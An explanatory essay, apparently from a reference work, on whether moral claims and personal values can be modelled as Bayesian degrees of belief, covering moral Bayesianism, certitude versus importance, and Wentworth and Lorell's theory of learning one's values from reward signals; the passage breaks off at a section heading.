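# Whether moral claims and goals can be treated as Bayesian beliefs about what should be

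## What it means to hold a belief about what should be

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of how strongly people should believe things and how they should change their minds when they get new evidence. It usually deals with factual questions, such as whether it will rain or whether a drug works. Some philosophers have proposed extending it to values, as have some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. If the extension works, a woman can assign a probability to the claim that she ought to give more to charity and revise it on evidence, much as she might revise her view about the weather. Critics reply that a value is not that kind of mental state, that nothing in the world could be evidence for one, or that nobody has yet stated the proposal precisely.

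A man hopes for years to leave the city and live on a farm. He buys one, spends a winter there, and tells a friend, "I thought I wanted this, but I was wrong." He may have discovered that he never wanted that life and had held a false belief about himself for years, or he may have wanted it until the winter changed what he wanted.

People often say that they *thought* they wanted something, when they could instead say "I used to feel one urge and now I feel another". In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, the alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2024) take this wording at face value. They argue that since it makes sense to talk this way, something in the head probably does work like a belief about one's own values.

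Some philosophers deny that people normally have to discover what they want. On Richard Moran's account, a rational person answers "do I want this?" by considering whether the thing is worth wanting, and she knows her desire because she has just made up her mind. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, thinks this misdescribes many ordinary cases. Her example is Katherine, a mother standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" come into her head. Katherine feels that she either does or doesn't want a second child, and that it matters which. Lawlor distinguishes the question of what Katherine wants from the question of what to want. The farmer's remark doesn't separate these questions. He may have been wrong about what he wanted, or wrong that such a life was worth wanting.

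### Credence and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Credences should obey the rules of probability. The credences in a complete set of rival possibilities should add up to 1, and the credence in a proposition should equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

One influential argument for these rules is about betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example in which someone has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and bets accordingly. She pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105 and gets $100 back whether or not the claim is true.

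The probability rules govern credences at a single time. Another rule covers learning, and a medical example from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how it works. In one population, 2% of women have breast cancer. A test is positive for 95% of the women who have it and for 10% of those who don't. If a woman tests positive, how confident should her doctor be that she has cancer?

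The 2% is the doctor's *prior*, her credence before the evidence. The 95% is a *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true, and the 10% is the likelihood of the same evidence if the patient is healthy. Of 1,000 such women, 20 have cancer, and 19 of those test positive. The other 980 are healthy, and 98 of those test positive too. The positive result rules out the 883 women who would have tested negative, leaving 117, of whom 19 have cancer. The doctor's credence should now be 19/117, or about 0.16.

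What the doctor has done is *conditionalize*: on learning the evidence E, she has made her new credence in the hypothesis H equal to her old credence in H given E. Bayes' rule is the formula for getting there from the prior and the likelihood:

new Cr(H) = Cr(E given H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E)

In the example, that is 0.95 × 0.02 divided by the overall probability of a positive result, 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98.

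A positive test raises the probability of cancer because it is more likely in women who have cancer than in women who don't. If the test also came out positive for only 10% of the women with cancer, the doctor's estimate would stay at 2% after a positive result. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and this also holds when the hypothesis is a claim about value.

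A person's conclusions also depend on their starting credences, or priors, which conditionalization does not supply. Schwarz imagines a castaway who sees a hundred birds on an island, all green. If he arrived firmly convinced that a hundred green birds would be followed by a pink one, he can conditionalize correctly and end up expecting a pink bird next. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the probability rules, while objective Bayesians also want it to be free of bias, which roughly means spreading credence evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise. The dispute also arises for any *value hypothesis*, meaning a claim about what is good, or about what someone values, to which a person assigns a credence.

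### Utility

Credences alone do not determine what an agent should do, so decision theory adds utility, which measures how much the agent wants an outcome. Schwarz uses the word for everything that motivates a person, including cravings, moral commitments, love, and the kind of person she would like to be. Utility once meant pleasure, and economists often tie it to wealth or welfare.

Schwarz's standard illustration is a mushroom that might be a delicious paddy straw or a deadly death cap. He gives a good meal utility +1, going hungry −1 and death −100, and supposes that the finder has credence 0.8 that the mushroom is safe. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Eating the mushroom has expected utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and leaving it alone has −1. A rational agent takes the option with the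 highest expected utility, so she leaves the mushroom alone.

Suppose a botanist then examines the mushroom and the finder's credence that it is safe rises to 0.99. The expected utility of eating it is now −0.01, which is higher than −1, so she should eat it. The evidence reversed her choice by changing her credence, while her utilities stayed the same, since she wants a meal and wants to stay alive as much as she did before. The proposal to treat values as beliefs would disturb this separation between credences and utilities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the Bayesian framework as resting on two core concepts, a measure of how strongly an agent believes a hypothesis and a measure of how much she desires an outcome.

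Credences and utilities also follow different arithmetic. If a picnic will be in one of three parks, the credence that it will be in Alder Park or Buckeye Park is the sum of the credences for each. But someone who would like the two parks equally should be as pleased to hear "Alder or Buckeye" as to hear "Alder", not twice as pleased. Richard Jeffrey found in the 1960s that the utility of "A or B", where A and B exclude each other, is the average of their utilities, weighted by how probable each is given that one of them is true.

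### Instrumental and final values

Jeffrey's rule seems to undo the separation, since it makes utilities depend on credences. Schwarz gives the example of someone who would like to win the lottery in order to travel the world. Winning and travelling has utility 10 for her, winning and staying at home has utility 0, and she is 90% confident that she would travel if she won, so winning has utility 9. If she then learned that her health would probably keep her at home, and her confidence fell to 20%, the utility of winning would fall to 2. Learning a fact about her health would make her want the money less.

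Nobody in the dispute about values finds this troubling. Money was an *instrumental value* for her, something she valued for what it would bring about, and instrumental values change with beliefs about cause and effect. Someone can want an invitation to a party, stop wanting it after hearing that Bob will be there, and want it again after hearing that there will be free beer, while caring about the same things throughout.

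A *final value* is something a person values for its own sake. Most people value relief from a headache this way. Schwarz describes someone who ultimately cares only about being free of pain and being admired. Her final values are four numbers, one for each combination: 5 for having both, 0 for being free of pain but not admired, 1 for being admired but in pain, and −5 for having neither. News can change how probable she thinks each combination is, but in the standard model it gives her no reason to change the four numbers. The model allows any set of credences to go with any set of final utilities. David Hume held a view of this kind in the eighteenth century. He thought two people could agree completely about what the world is like and differ about what they want it to be like, without either having made a mistake.

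So the dispute is about final values. If the farmer wanted quiet and then found a motorway behind the barn, he was wrong about a fact, and the standard model covers his mistake. The case is harder if the farm was just as he had pictured it, he had wanted that life for its own sake, and he still says he was wrong.

### Whether a moral judgement is a belief at all

A credence is a degree of belief that something is true, so it matters whether moral judgements can be true or false. *Cognitivism* is the view that moral judgements are beliefs, and that sentences like "lying is wrong" are true or false in the way other statements are. *Noncognitivism* is the view that they are some other attitude, such as disapproval or a plan for how to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* compares making a moral judgement, as noncognitivists understand it, to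 booing. A person who boos expresses dislike without stating that she dislikes anything, so she has said nothing that could be false.

Cognitivism holds that moral judgements are beliefs, but it does not require that any of them be true, or that moral facts be independent of people's attitudes. Error theorists, for example, are cognitivists who think every moral statement is false. On one subjectivist version of cognitivism, "this is right" means "I approve of this", which states a belief about the speaker's own mind and is true if the speaker does approve.

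### Three things "a belief about what should be" can mean

One meaning is *a credence in a moral proposition*. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine Alice, who could spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether she is obliged to give the money away. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, considers the prospects for treating such moral uncertainty more or less as people treat uncertainty about facts, which means giving moral claims probabilities between 0 and 1.

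If Alice has credence 0.7 that she must donate, the number measures how sure she is, not how much she wants to donate. Only a further thesis, Desire-as-Belief, would link the strength of a rational person's desire for something to her belief that it is good. Evidence for Alice's obligation would be anything more probable if the obligation exists than if it does not. The is-ought gap, the claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is, raises the question of whether a fact about the world could ever be such evidence.

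The phrase can also mean *a credence about one's own values*. Here the hypothesis is psychological: that Katherine wants another child, or that the farmer never cared for farm life. It needs no moral facts, and a noncognitivist can accept it without strain. A person can also be right about such a hypothesis and still be badly wrong about what is good, as when someone learns from a therapist that she wants revenge. (For the subjectivist who equates "right" with "approved of by me", the gap between this meaning and Alice's closes.)

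Wentworth and Lorell use this meaning when they write of a map of one's values. They distinguish a person's values from what she says she prefers and what she chooses, though both are useful clues. Evidence would be whatever the values help to cause. In Katherine's case, this includes the envy she may feel at an acquaintance's pregnancy, or the way she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. In Wentworth and Lorell's proposal, it is the brain's reward signals.

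Last, the phrase can mean *a goal that a mind stores in the same format as a prediction*. This idea comes from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce any mismatch between prediction and input. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) explains that a brain can remove a mismatch by revising the prediction to fit the world or by changing the world to fit the prediction. On this account, a person reaches for a mug because her brain predicts that her hand is already on it, and her arm moves until the prediction comes true. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), the alignment researcher Richard Ngo borrows from these theories for his notion of a goal-model, which is the same type of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how an agent wants the world to be.

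Engineers who build artificial agents using a framework called active inference write an agent's goal as a probability distribution. *Active Inference* (2026) describes preferences as the logarithms of prior probabilities over what the agent will observe. An agent that gives "warm" a probability of 0.9 and "cold" 0.1 in this distribution seeks warmth. Unlike Alice's 0.7, the 0.9 measures how strongly the agent favours an outcome, and it involves no claim that warmth is good or that the agent values it. The vocabulary can hide this difference, as when the review *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* defines goals as prior beliefs about the outcomes "we realistically expect (hope)" to reach. For a goal of this kind, evidence would be an observation that fails to match it, and the agent may respond by acting on the world and leaving the goal unchanged.

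## The view that moral judgements are degrees of belief

In *Reasoning with comparative moral judgements*, Nissan-Rozen (2017) uses the term *moral Bayesianism* for the view that moral judgements are beliefs and come in degrees, as beliefs about the weather do. Alice's credence of 0.7 that she must give her £20 away is one such belief. He adds that the degrees ought to obey the laws of probability. Noncognitivists reject the view, as do cognitivists who think a person either has a moral belief or lacks it. Nissan-Rozen knows of no published defence of all-or-nothing moral belief, though he has often heard the idea in conversation.

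### Certitude and importance

Ruth has credence 0.99 that it is wrong to tell a colleague a small lie about why she missed a meeting, but she thinks the lie is only slightly wrong. She has credence 0.6 that eating meat is gravely wrong and 0.4 that there is nothing wrong with it. So she is more confident that the lie is wrong, although she thinks that eating meat, if it is wrong, is far worse.

A person's *certitude* is how sure they are that an act is wrong, and the act's *importance* is how wrong they think it is. The philosopher Michael Smith used this distinction to argue against noncognitivism in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002, reprinted 2004).

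Cognitivists can account for both importance and certitude. Importance is part of what Ruth believes, that eating meat is *gravely* wrong, and certitude is how strongly she believes it. On a simple noncognitivist view, her judgement is instead a desire that people not eat meat, or a feeling of disapproval. According to Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, Smith's main premise is that desires have only two features that could account for importance and certitude, their strength and how well that strength holds up under new information.

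If the strength of Ruth's disapproval represents certitude, she must disapprove of the lie more than of eating meat, and nothing in her attitude reflects her view that eating meat would be worse if it is wrong. If the strength represents importance, she disapproves more of eating meat, and nothing in her attitude reflects her doubts about whether it is wrong.

Combining certitude and importance doesn't work either. Suppose the strength of disapproval is certitude multiplied by importance, with a slight wrong scored as 1 and a grave wrong as 50. Ruth's disapproval of the lie is then 0.99, and her disapproval of eating meat is 30. But someone who was certain that eating meat was a moderate wrong, scored at 30, would disapprove of it exactly as strongly, even though Ruth is unsure and this person is not. A good argument that animals' interests count for little might bring Ruth's disapproval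 close to zero.

The remaining feature is stability, which Smith calls robustness. It can also vary independently of certitude. In *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe someone who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she reads. She is very sure each day, but her opinions are not at all stable. They also describe someone who thinks it very unlikely that insects have rights, and still thinks so after reading more about it. Her opinion has become more stable, though she is no more certain of it.

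Smith considers whether the noncognitivist could get a second scale by treating valuing something as desiring to desire it. Certitude would be the strength of the higher desire, and importance the strength of the desire it is about. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, summarises Smith's two objections. The first is that nothing explains why the scales should be assigned this way rather than the reverse. The second is that the proposal gets motivation wrong. A desire that someone merely wishes she had can't move her, so she would always act on the judgement with more certitude. In fact, people sometimes act on a faint worry about something terrible, and sometimes on a firm conviction about something minor.

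This is a strong argument against treating a moral judgement as one feeling with one strength. It is weaker support for the claim that certitude is credence in a moral proposition, because noncognitivists can add other kinds of belief to their account. Ridge, for example, equates certitude with confidence about what an ideal adviser would recommend. The argument also doesn't show that certitude follows the rules of probability. *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, by Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril, reports experiments that test whether it does.

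### Accepting claims that cannot all be true

Degrees of belief also help with a common predicament in moral philosophy. In one trolley case, a bystander can save five people by pulling a switch that sends a train onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a fat man off a bridge into the train's path. About 70% of people think it is permissible to pull the switch and impermissible to push the man. Nissan-Rozen agrees with both judgements. After many papers, lectures and discussions, he is also inclined to believe that the cases have no morally significant difference. He regards these three claims as inconsistent but still tends to accept each of them.

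If beliefs are all or nothing, it looks irrational to believe each of three claims while being certain that they are not all true. A Bayesian can describe this state as coherent. Suppose there are three possibilities, each with credence 1/3, and a different one of the claims is false in each. Every claim then has credence 2/3, and the credence that all three are true is 0. Similarly, someone who holds a lottery ticket can believe of each ticket that it will lose, while being certain that one of them will win.

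A referee objected that people also find any *two* of the claims plausible together, whereas here each pair has a credence of only 1/3. The objection has some force, because if all three claims together have credence 0, at most one pair can be true, so the pairs can't all have credences above 1/3. Nissan-Rozen's alternative gives each pair 14/24, but only by giving 9/24 to all three together, a combination he had called inconsistent.

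### Revising a ranking

Nissan-Rozen offers the trolley case as motivation. His main argument is about how people change their minds, and it concerns comparative moral judgements (judgements that one act is morally better than another).

Suppose Daniel thinks a gift to a hospital would be better than one to a school, and a gift to a school better than one to a museum. A friend then persuades him that the museum gift would be better than the hospital gift. He has to drop at least one of his first two judgements, because all three together would form a circle.

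The argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that moral comparisons should be *transitive*, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The second is that people can reason with these comparisons, which requires at least that considerations they regard as irrelevant don't affect their revisions. The third is that if moral judgements have no degrees, revision is all or nothing, so Daniel starts with a ranking, takes in a new comparison, and ends with a ranking.

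Nissan-Rozen represents this process as a function that takes the current ranking and the new comparison and returns a new ranking. He imposes three conditions:

- *Stability:* a comparison that already agrees with the ranking leaves the ranking as it was.
- *Respectfulness:* the new ranking includes the new comparison.
- *Commutativity:* when two new comparisons are consistent with each other, the order in which they arrive makes no difference to the final ranking.

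He proves that no function meets all three. Daniel's original ranking is H > S > M, and X is the ranking he reaches from it after learning M > H.

Suppose he also hears an argument for H > S. If he hears it first, then by Stability his ranking doesn't change, and learning M > H then changes it to X. If he hears it second, his ranking is already X, and by Respectfulness his final ranking must put H above S. By Commutativity, his final ranking is the same in either order, so it is X. X therefore puts H above S, and must be M > H > S.

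Now suppose the extra argument was for S > M. The same steps show that X puts S above M, so X must be S > M > H. But X is a single ranking, so it can't be both.

Nissan-Rozen concludes that someone whose moral judgements are all-or-nothing must either accept that the order of the arguments matters or give up the idea that people can reason with moral comparisons. He thinks the order clearly does not matter, unless the person holds some odd belief, such as that God communicates through it.

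The proof depends heavily on the function's limited input. When Daniel hears the argument for H > S first, his ranking doesn't change, so the function's input contains no record of that argument when he learns M > H. If he remembered which comparisons he had heard arguments for, he could keep those and drop the remaining one. He would then reach the same ranking in either order, and his judgements would still be all or nothing. Nissan-Rozen argues that people who attach degrees of confidence to all-or-nothing judgements have become Bayesians under another name, but this reply doesn't cover Daniel's case, because a list of arguments heard is not a degree of confidence. The theorem therefore rules out all-or-nothing reasoning only for someone who remembers just his conclusions.

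Does a Bayesian do any better? If Daniel becomes certain of each new comparison, he can conditionalize, and the order makes no difference. But moral arguments seldom produce certainty. For evidence that only shifts a credence, Bayesians use a rule due to Richard Jeffrey. When the credence in A changes, the credence in any other claim B becomes

new Cr(B) = new Cr(A) × old Cr(B given A) + new Cr(not A) × old Cr(B given not A)

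The result of Jeffrey's rule can depend on the order of the updates when A and B are relevant to each other. Moral comparisons among three acts are relevant to each other, and Nissan-Rozen finds that order matters for the same pairs of comparisons he used in his proof. The rule gives the same result in either order for both pairs only if Daniel's original ranking had credence 0.

He answers by separating a piece of evidence from its effect on a particular person. Suppose that one argument raises Daniel's credence in a claim from 0.2 to 0.4, and another then raises it from 0.4 to 0.6. The strength of each argument can be measured by how much it multiplies the odds, which are the credence that the claim is true divided by the credence that it is false. The first argument multiplies the odds by 8/3 and the second by 9/4. If Daniel had heard them in the opposite order, his credence would have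 gone from 0.2 to 0.36 and then to the same 0.6. Hartry Field showed in 1978 that order doesn't affect the final credence when each piece of evidence has a fixed multiplier. It is less clear whether moral arguments have one. Nissan-Rozen believes that they do, and he leaves readers to check this against their own examples.

Credences can also lead to circular choices. If Daniel divides his credence equally among the rankings H > S > M, S > M > H and M > H > S, he gives credence 0 to any circular ranking but credence 2/3 to each of H > S, S > M and M > H. If he always acts on the likelier comparison, he will choose H over S, S over M and M over H.

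### Betting on a moral claim

None of this explains why moral credences should obey the probability rules. Nissan-Rozen doesn't argue for this, and says only that he sees no special reason for the standard arguments to fail in the moral case. In *Bayesian Variations*, his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Vallinder (2018) examines whether those arguments work for moral beliefs as well as factual ones. His conclusions assume cognitivism.

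The first argument is about betting. In a moral version, a woman has credence 0.75 that eating meat is gravely wrong and 0.30 that it is not, so she spends $105 on tickets that are sure to return $100.

A bet on whether eating meat is gravely wrong, unlike a bet on a horse race, can't be settled by any event that both sides would accept. Vallinder replies that many factual bets have the same defect. Nobody could ever collect on a bet about how fast the universe will be expanding after all intelligent life has died out, but the probability rules still apply to beliefs about it. A critic may answer that people at least know what would make that bet a winner. For moral bets, Vallinder says it is enough to imagine a bettor who believes that God, or some similarly reliable being, will tell her the truth. This makes the bet intelligible, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the moral credences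 of actual people, who expect no such announcement.

A further difficulty is that the value of $100 may depend on which moral theory is true. A purely utilitarian theory and a purely egalitarian one might value the same sum differently. The price someone would pay for a ticket then reflects both how likely she thinks the claim is and how much the winnings would matter if it were true. Vallinder borrows a solution from the philosopher David Christensen, who imagines a "simple agent" that cares only about money and values every dollar equally. If her credence in a claim is 0.75, then $75 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, whether or not she ever gambles. If her credences make bets that guarantee a loss look fair, they are faulty, and they would be just as faulty in someone who cared about other things.

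The simple agent must ignore her own moral views when she prices a bet. Even if she is fairly sure that she owes the money to the poor, she has to set the price as if this made no difference to her. Vallinder thinks a rational person could do this, but concedes that anyone who disagrees will find the argument less compelling.

Another standard argument infers a person's credences from her preferences. It works poorly for morality, because someone who would rather spend £20 on dinner may believe that giving the money away would be better. Vallinder considers starting from her moral evaluations instead, but this would require all moral theories to be comparable on one scale of value, and he doubts that they are.

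### Closeness to the truth

The accuracy argument, which needs no tickets, assumes that credences are better the closer they are to the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A common measure of error squares each credence's distance from the truth and adds up the results. For the woman with credences 0.75 and 0.30, the error is 0.1525 if eating meat is gravely wrong and 1.0525 if it is not. If she changed her credences to 0.725 and 0.275, which add up to 1, her error would fall to 0.15125 in the first case and 1.05125 in the second. She can work out that the change is an improvement in both cases without knowing anything about ethics.

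Vallinder cites a general result that Predd and colleagues proved in 2009. It applies to every measure of accuracy by which rational people expect their own credences to do better than any others. On any such measure, if a set of credences breaks the probability rules, another set follows them and is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be, but no set is more accurate in every case than one that already follows the rules.

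This argument suits moral claims better than the betting argument does because, although it requires that there be a moral truth, nobody has to discover that truth or agree on it. If "eating meat is gravely wrong" only expresses an attitude, a credence of 0.75 in it can't be near the truth or far from it. Vallinder leaves open whether noncognitivists could restate the argument in their own terms.

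He also doubts that the evidence in ethics supports exact numbers. Physicists have measured Planck's constant to at least ten significant figures, but if welfare and equality are both valuable, probably no one will ever establish the rate of exchange between them that precisely. So Ruth may be unable to say whether her credence about meat is 0.6 or 0.57, and it would not be irrational to leave the matter open. Vallinder thinks his arguments establish at best that moral credences should fit a *set* of probability assignments, which may differ on the exact figure.

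### Moral truths that could not have been otherwise

Philosophers often treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. It is raining in some possible worlds and dry in others, so the claim that it is raining can have any probability from 0 to 1. Basic moral principles seem different. It is natural to think that if utilitarianism is true, it would have been true whatever else had happened. It would then hold in every possible world if true and in none if false, and the rules of probability would require credence 1 or 0 in it accordingly. Anyone unsure about utilitarianism would therefore be irrational, however little evidence she had.

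Both arguments for probabilistic credence face the same difficulty. Assigning 1 to the correct moral theory and 0 to the rest would be more accurate than any other assignment in every possible world, and anyone who bet against the correct theory would lose in every possible world.

Yet some non-moral claims are the same in this respect. On the usual view, water is H2O in every possible world, because nothing with a different composition would be water. Someone in the early nineteenth century who bet that water was not H2O was therefore bound to lose. He was ignorant of chemistry, but his credences could still have been coherent. The natural reply is that credence should range over whatever a thinker cannot rule out, even if some of it is in fact impossible.

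Vallinder builds this into his model by using moral theories in place of possible worlds. He treats a moral claim as the set of theories on which it is true. Following the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List, he takes a theory to specify which properties of an act matter in each situation and how they weigh against one another. Suppose Ruth gives credence 0.35 to a utilitarian theory that counts animal suffering fully, 0.25 to a theory on which animals have rights, and 0.4 to one that permits eating meat. If the first two imply that eating meat is gravely wrong, her credence in that claim is 0.6. The claim's importance depends on what the theories imply, while her certitude depends on how she divides her credence among them.

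Vallinder adopts Anna Mahtani's definition of a sure loss to repair the betting argument. A set of bets is a sure loss only if it would lose money under every interpretation of the non-logical words in the claims being bet on. "Utilitarianism is true" could be true under some interpretations and false under others, so a person can doubt it without exposing herself to a sure loss. He adapts the accuracy argument in the same way.

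The repair works, but it leaves logic as the only constraint on the bettor. The test still rules out having credence 0.9 that lying is wrong and 0.9 that it is not wrong. But "wrong" and "permissible" are different non-logical words, and under some interpretation the same act is both, so someone can pass the test with credence 0.9 that lying is wrong and 0.9 that it is permissible. The test doesn't exclude circular rankings either, because "better than" can be reinterpreted as a circular relation. A Bayesian who wants to give such rankings credence 0 has to leave out the theories that contain them, and needs a further argument for doing so.

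### Changing a moral credence

A fact can change a moral credence if the model includes both facts and moral theories. Vallinder pairs each possible world with each moral theory and spreads credence over the pairs. Ruth can then conditionalize on the fact that a friend whose judgement she trusts told her eating meat is gravely wrong. If she thinks her friend would say so with probability 0.7 if it were true and 0.3 if it were not, her credence in the claim should rise from 0.6 to about 0.78. Her credence in the theories that imply the claim should also rise, and her credence in the one that denies it should fall.

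A person's own feelings can play the same part. If Ruth feels unexpectedly guilty after eating a steak, and she believes that guilt tends to accompany wrongdoing, she should become more confident that she did something wrong. If she thinks guilt merely keeps people obedient, she should not. She applies the same updating rule in both cases but reaches different answers because her prior beliefs about guilt differ.

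Other kinds of moral learning don't fit the rule. Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up connected to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. Someone new to this case probably had no credence about whether she would be obliged to stay connected, because she had never thought of such a situation. Conditionalization only redistributes credence among possibilities a person has already considered, so it can't describe how she learns from this case. Vallinder calls becoming aware of a new possibility *awareness growth*. He argues that it is central to the usual method of moral philosophy, in which people adjust principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, and that rationality constrains it much less tightly than it constrains conditionalization.

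## The view that people learn their own values from reward

When Ruth feels guilty after eating a steak, she can treat the feeling as evidence about what is wrong and also about herself, since it may show that she cares about animals more than she realised. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell build a general theory on the second kind of inference. They think people hold beliefs about what they value and revise them in response to reward signals from the brain. They use "reward" loosely, for the physiological signals behind feelings like the pleasure of a good meal or disgust at a rotten one.

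The theory depends on a distinction between learning and learning *about*. A cyclist can learn to balance through many small corrections without having a mental description of the bicycle. A geologist learns about a rock by correcting her description of it when she finds a mistake. Wentworth and Lorell argue that people learn about their values the way the geologist learns about the rock, and they cite as evidence remarks like the farmer's "I thought I wanted this".

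A commenter on the post pointed out that people also say "I used to care deeply about that, but I don't any more", which describes a change in values without implying that the old ones were mistaken. So everyday speech shows that people have the idea of being wrong about their values but apply it only in some cases. Such speech is weak evidence about how the brain works, since common phrases can be inaccurate, as when people say that the sun goes down.

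If there are beliefs about values, something has to serve as evidence for them. The state of the outside world doesn't seem to settle what anyone should pursue. Wentworth and Lorell were also puzzled about the role of reward, which clearly influences what people come to value but isn't the same thing as their values. They propose to solve both problems together by treating reward as the evidence. (Whether this crosses the is-ought gap, as their title says, is a separate dispute.)

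### Eating ant larvae

Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a plate of escamoles, which are edible ant larvae. They give no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. A diner who dislikes most unfamiliar food tries escamoles without knowing what they are. Her credence that they are good by her values is 0.2. She gives herself a 0.8 probability of enjoying them if they are good by her values, and 0.2 if they aren't. She enjoys them, and her credence rises to 0.5.

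Someone then tells her what she has eaten. She pictures herself chewing squirming larvae and feels disgust. Suppose that disgust has probability 0.1 if escamoles are good by her values and 0.8 if they are not. Her new credence is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 0.11

Ordinary facts can also change this credence. If a friend tells her that escamoles are very healthy, and she already believes that she values health, her credence should go up even though she feels no new pleasure.

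Later she reflects that the idea of putting any insect in her mouth revolts her. If a hard-wired aversion would have caused her disgust whether or not escamoles were good by her values, then the disgust was equally probable either way and isn't evidence for or against them. Leaving the health news aside, her credence should have stayed at 0.5.

Statisticians call this *explaining away*. Lorell illustrates it with a wet pavement that either rain or a randomly timed sprinkler could have caused. Suppose each has an independent 30% chance of happening on a given night, and either is enough to wet the pavement. Someone who sees the wet pavement should raise her credence in rain from 0.3 to about 0.59. If she then learns that the sprinkler was on, she should lower it back to 0.3.

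In Wentworth and Lorell's story, the diner only partly reverses her judgement, which is right if she isn't sure that the aversion contributed to her disgust. If the aversion had a 50% chance of causing disgust independently of her values, the probability of disgust would be 0.55 if escamoles are good by her values and 0.9 if not. Her credence that they are good should then be about 0.38.

These credences affect what she does. Wentworth and Lorell picture a person as maximising expected utility while averaging over her uncertainty about her own values. If a second plate is worth +5 to her when escamoles are good by her values and −2 when they aren't, its expected utility is about −1.2 at credence 0.11 and +1.5 at credence 0.5. The diner can know everything about the plate and still be unsure what it is worth to her, whereas the mushroom finder in Schwarz's example knew her utilities and was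 unsure only about the mushroom.

In the comments, Johannes Mayer raised the harder case of a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone, but who doesn't endorse hurting people and avoids it. Lorell replied that the sadist can reason as the diner does. The pleasure could come from a hard-wired response or from valuing other people's pain, and once he is sure of the hard-wired response, the pleasure is weaker evidence that he values their pain. But explaining away the pleasure can only return him to the credence he had before he felt it. To be confident that he doesn't value hurting people, he needs other evidence, such as distress at seeing someone else hurt. Mayer thought the sadist had two values of different kinds, the built-in pleasure and a wish for other people to be happy.

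Wentworth and Lorell think their theory predicts explaining away, because if people learn about values as they learn about anything else, their reasoning about values should show the usual Bayesian patterns. The escamoles story fits this prediction, but there is another possible explanation. The diner may simply dislike being squeamish, and that preference may outweigh her disgust without her having discovered anything. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to test whether people discount their disgust by about as much as the probabilities require.

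### Values as a pattern in the rewards

Saying that someone is learning about something suggests that her beliefs are getting closer to a fact about it. One commenter accepted that desires shift as people think and learn, but doubted that they converge on anything. The reply was that the theory doesn't require them to. According to the theory, the brain models the world *as though* a person's values existed. Similarly, a program built to believe that it lives inside a computer game, but connected to a webcam, would try to learn the positions of game objects that don't exist.

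This defence leaves open whether people's beliefs about their values are about anything. Wentworth and Lorell take up the question in their follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, by imagining a television showing computer-generated footage of a strange object. The object doesn't exist anywhere, but a viewer can notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will still be there when that side comes back into view. The footage is much easier to describe as many views of one object than as millions of unrelated coloured dots. In this sense, viewers can be right or wrong about the object.

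Wentworth and Lorell say the same about values, with reward signals in place of the screen. On their view, a person's values are the consistent set of valuations that most compactly accounts for her rewards. Suppose a woman kept a diary of a thousand pleasant and unpleasant moments. If "she enjoys solving problems and hates being hurried" predicts nearly all of them, that sentence and a list of exceptions will be far shorter than the diary. Wentworth and Lorell accept that whether rewards compress well in this way is an empirical question, and that if they don't, a sceptic who says there are no values to learn about is right.

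Their account gives a way to tell whether the man who hated his farm had been wrong about what he wanted or had changed. If he had been bored on every earlier visit to a farm and ignored his boredom, one description covers his rewards before and after the purchase, so his values stayed the same and his beliefs about them changed. If he had enjoyed the earlier visits and the enjoyment then stopped for good, covering his rewards takes two descriptions and the date of the switch between them, so his values changed.

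In Wentworth and Lorell's example of a changed belief, someone thinks he values power but feels unexpectedly squeamish when he gets a chance to gain it by hurting others. On reflection, he realises he would have felt this way at any earlier time. Their examples of changed values are ageing and pregnancy, when the body starts rewarding different things and keeps doing so.

The farmer's rewards may also fit a third description. Perhaps he has always enjoyed farms for a weekend and disliked them for a winter. A commenter raised a similar problem about rats, which find salt unpleasant at first but rewarding when they are starved of it. The commenter thought it more illuminating to say that the rats had always valued a stable internal state than that they had come to value salt. Wentworth and Lorell replied that the right description is the one that compresses the rewards better. If one constant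 value accounts for the rewards more compactly than two successive ones, there was no change.

That rule is clear, but it needs a fixed way to measure the length of a description. "Values a stable internal state" is short for someone who already has the concept but long for someone who has to spell it out. This hardly matters when one description is far shorter than its rivals. In close cases, and the farmer's may be one, the choice of vocabulary could determine whether he counts as having changed his mind or his values.

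### Learning about the food

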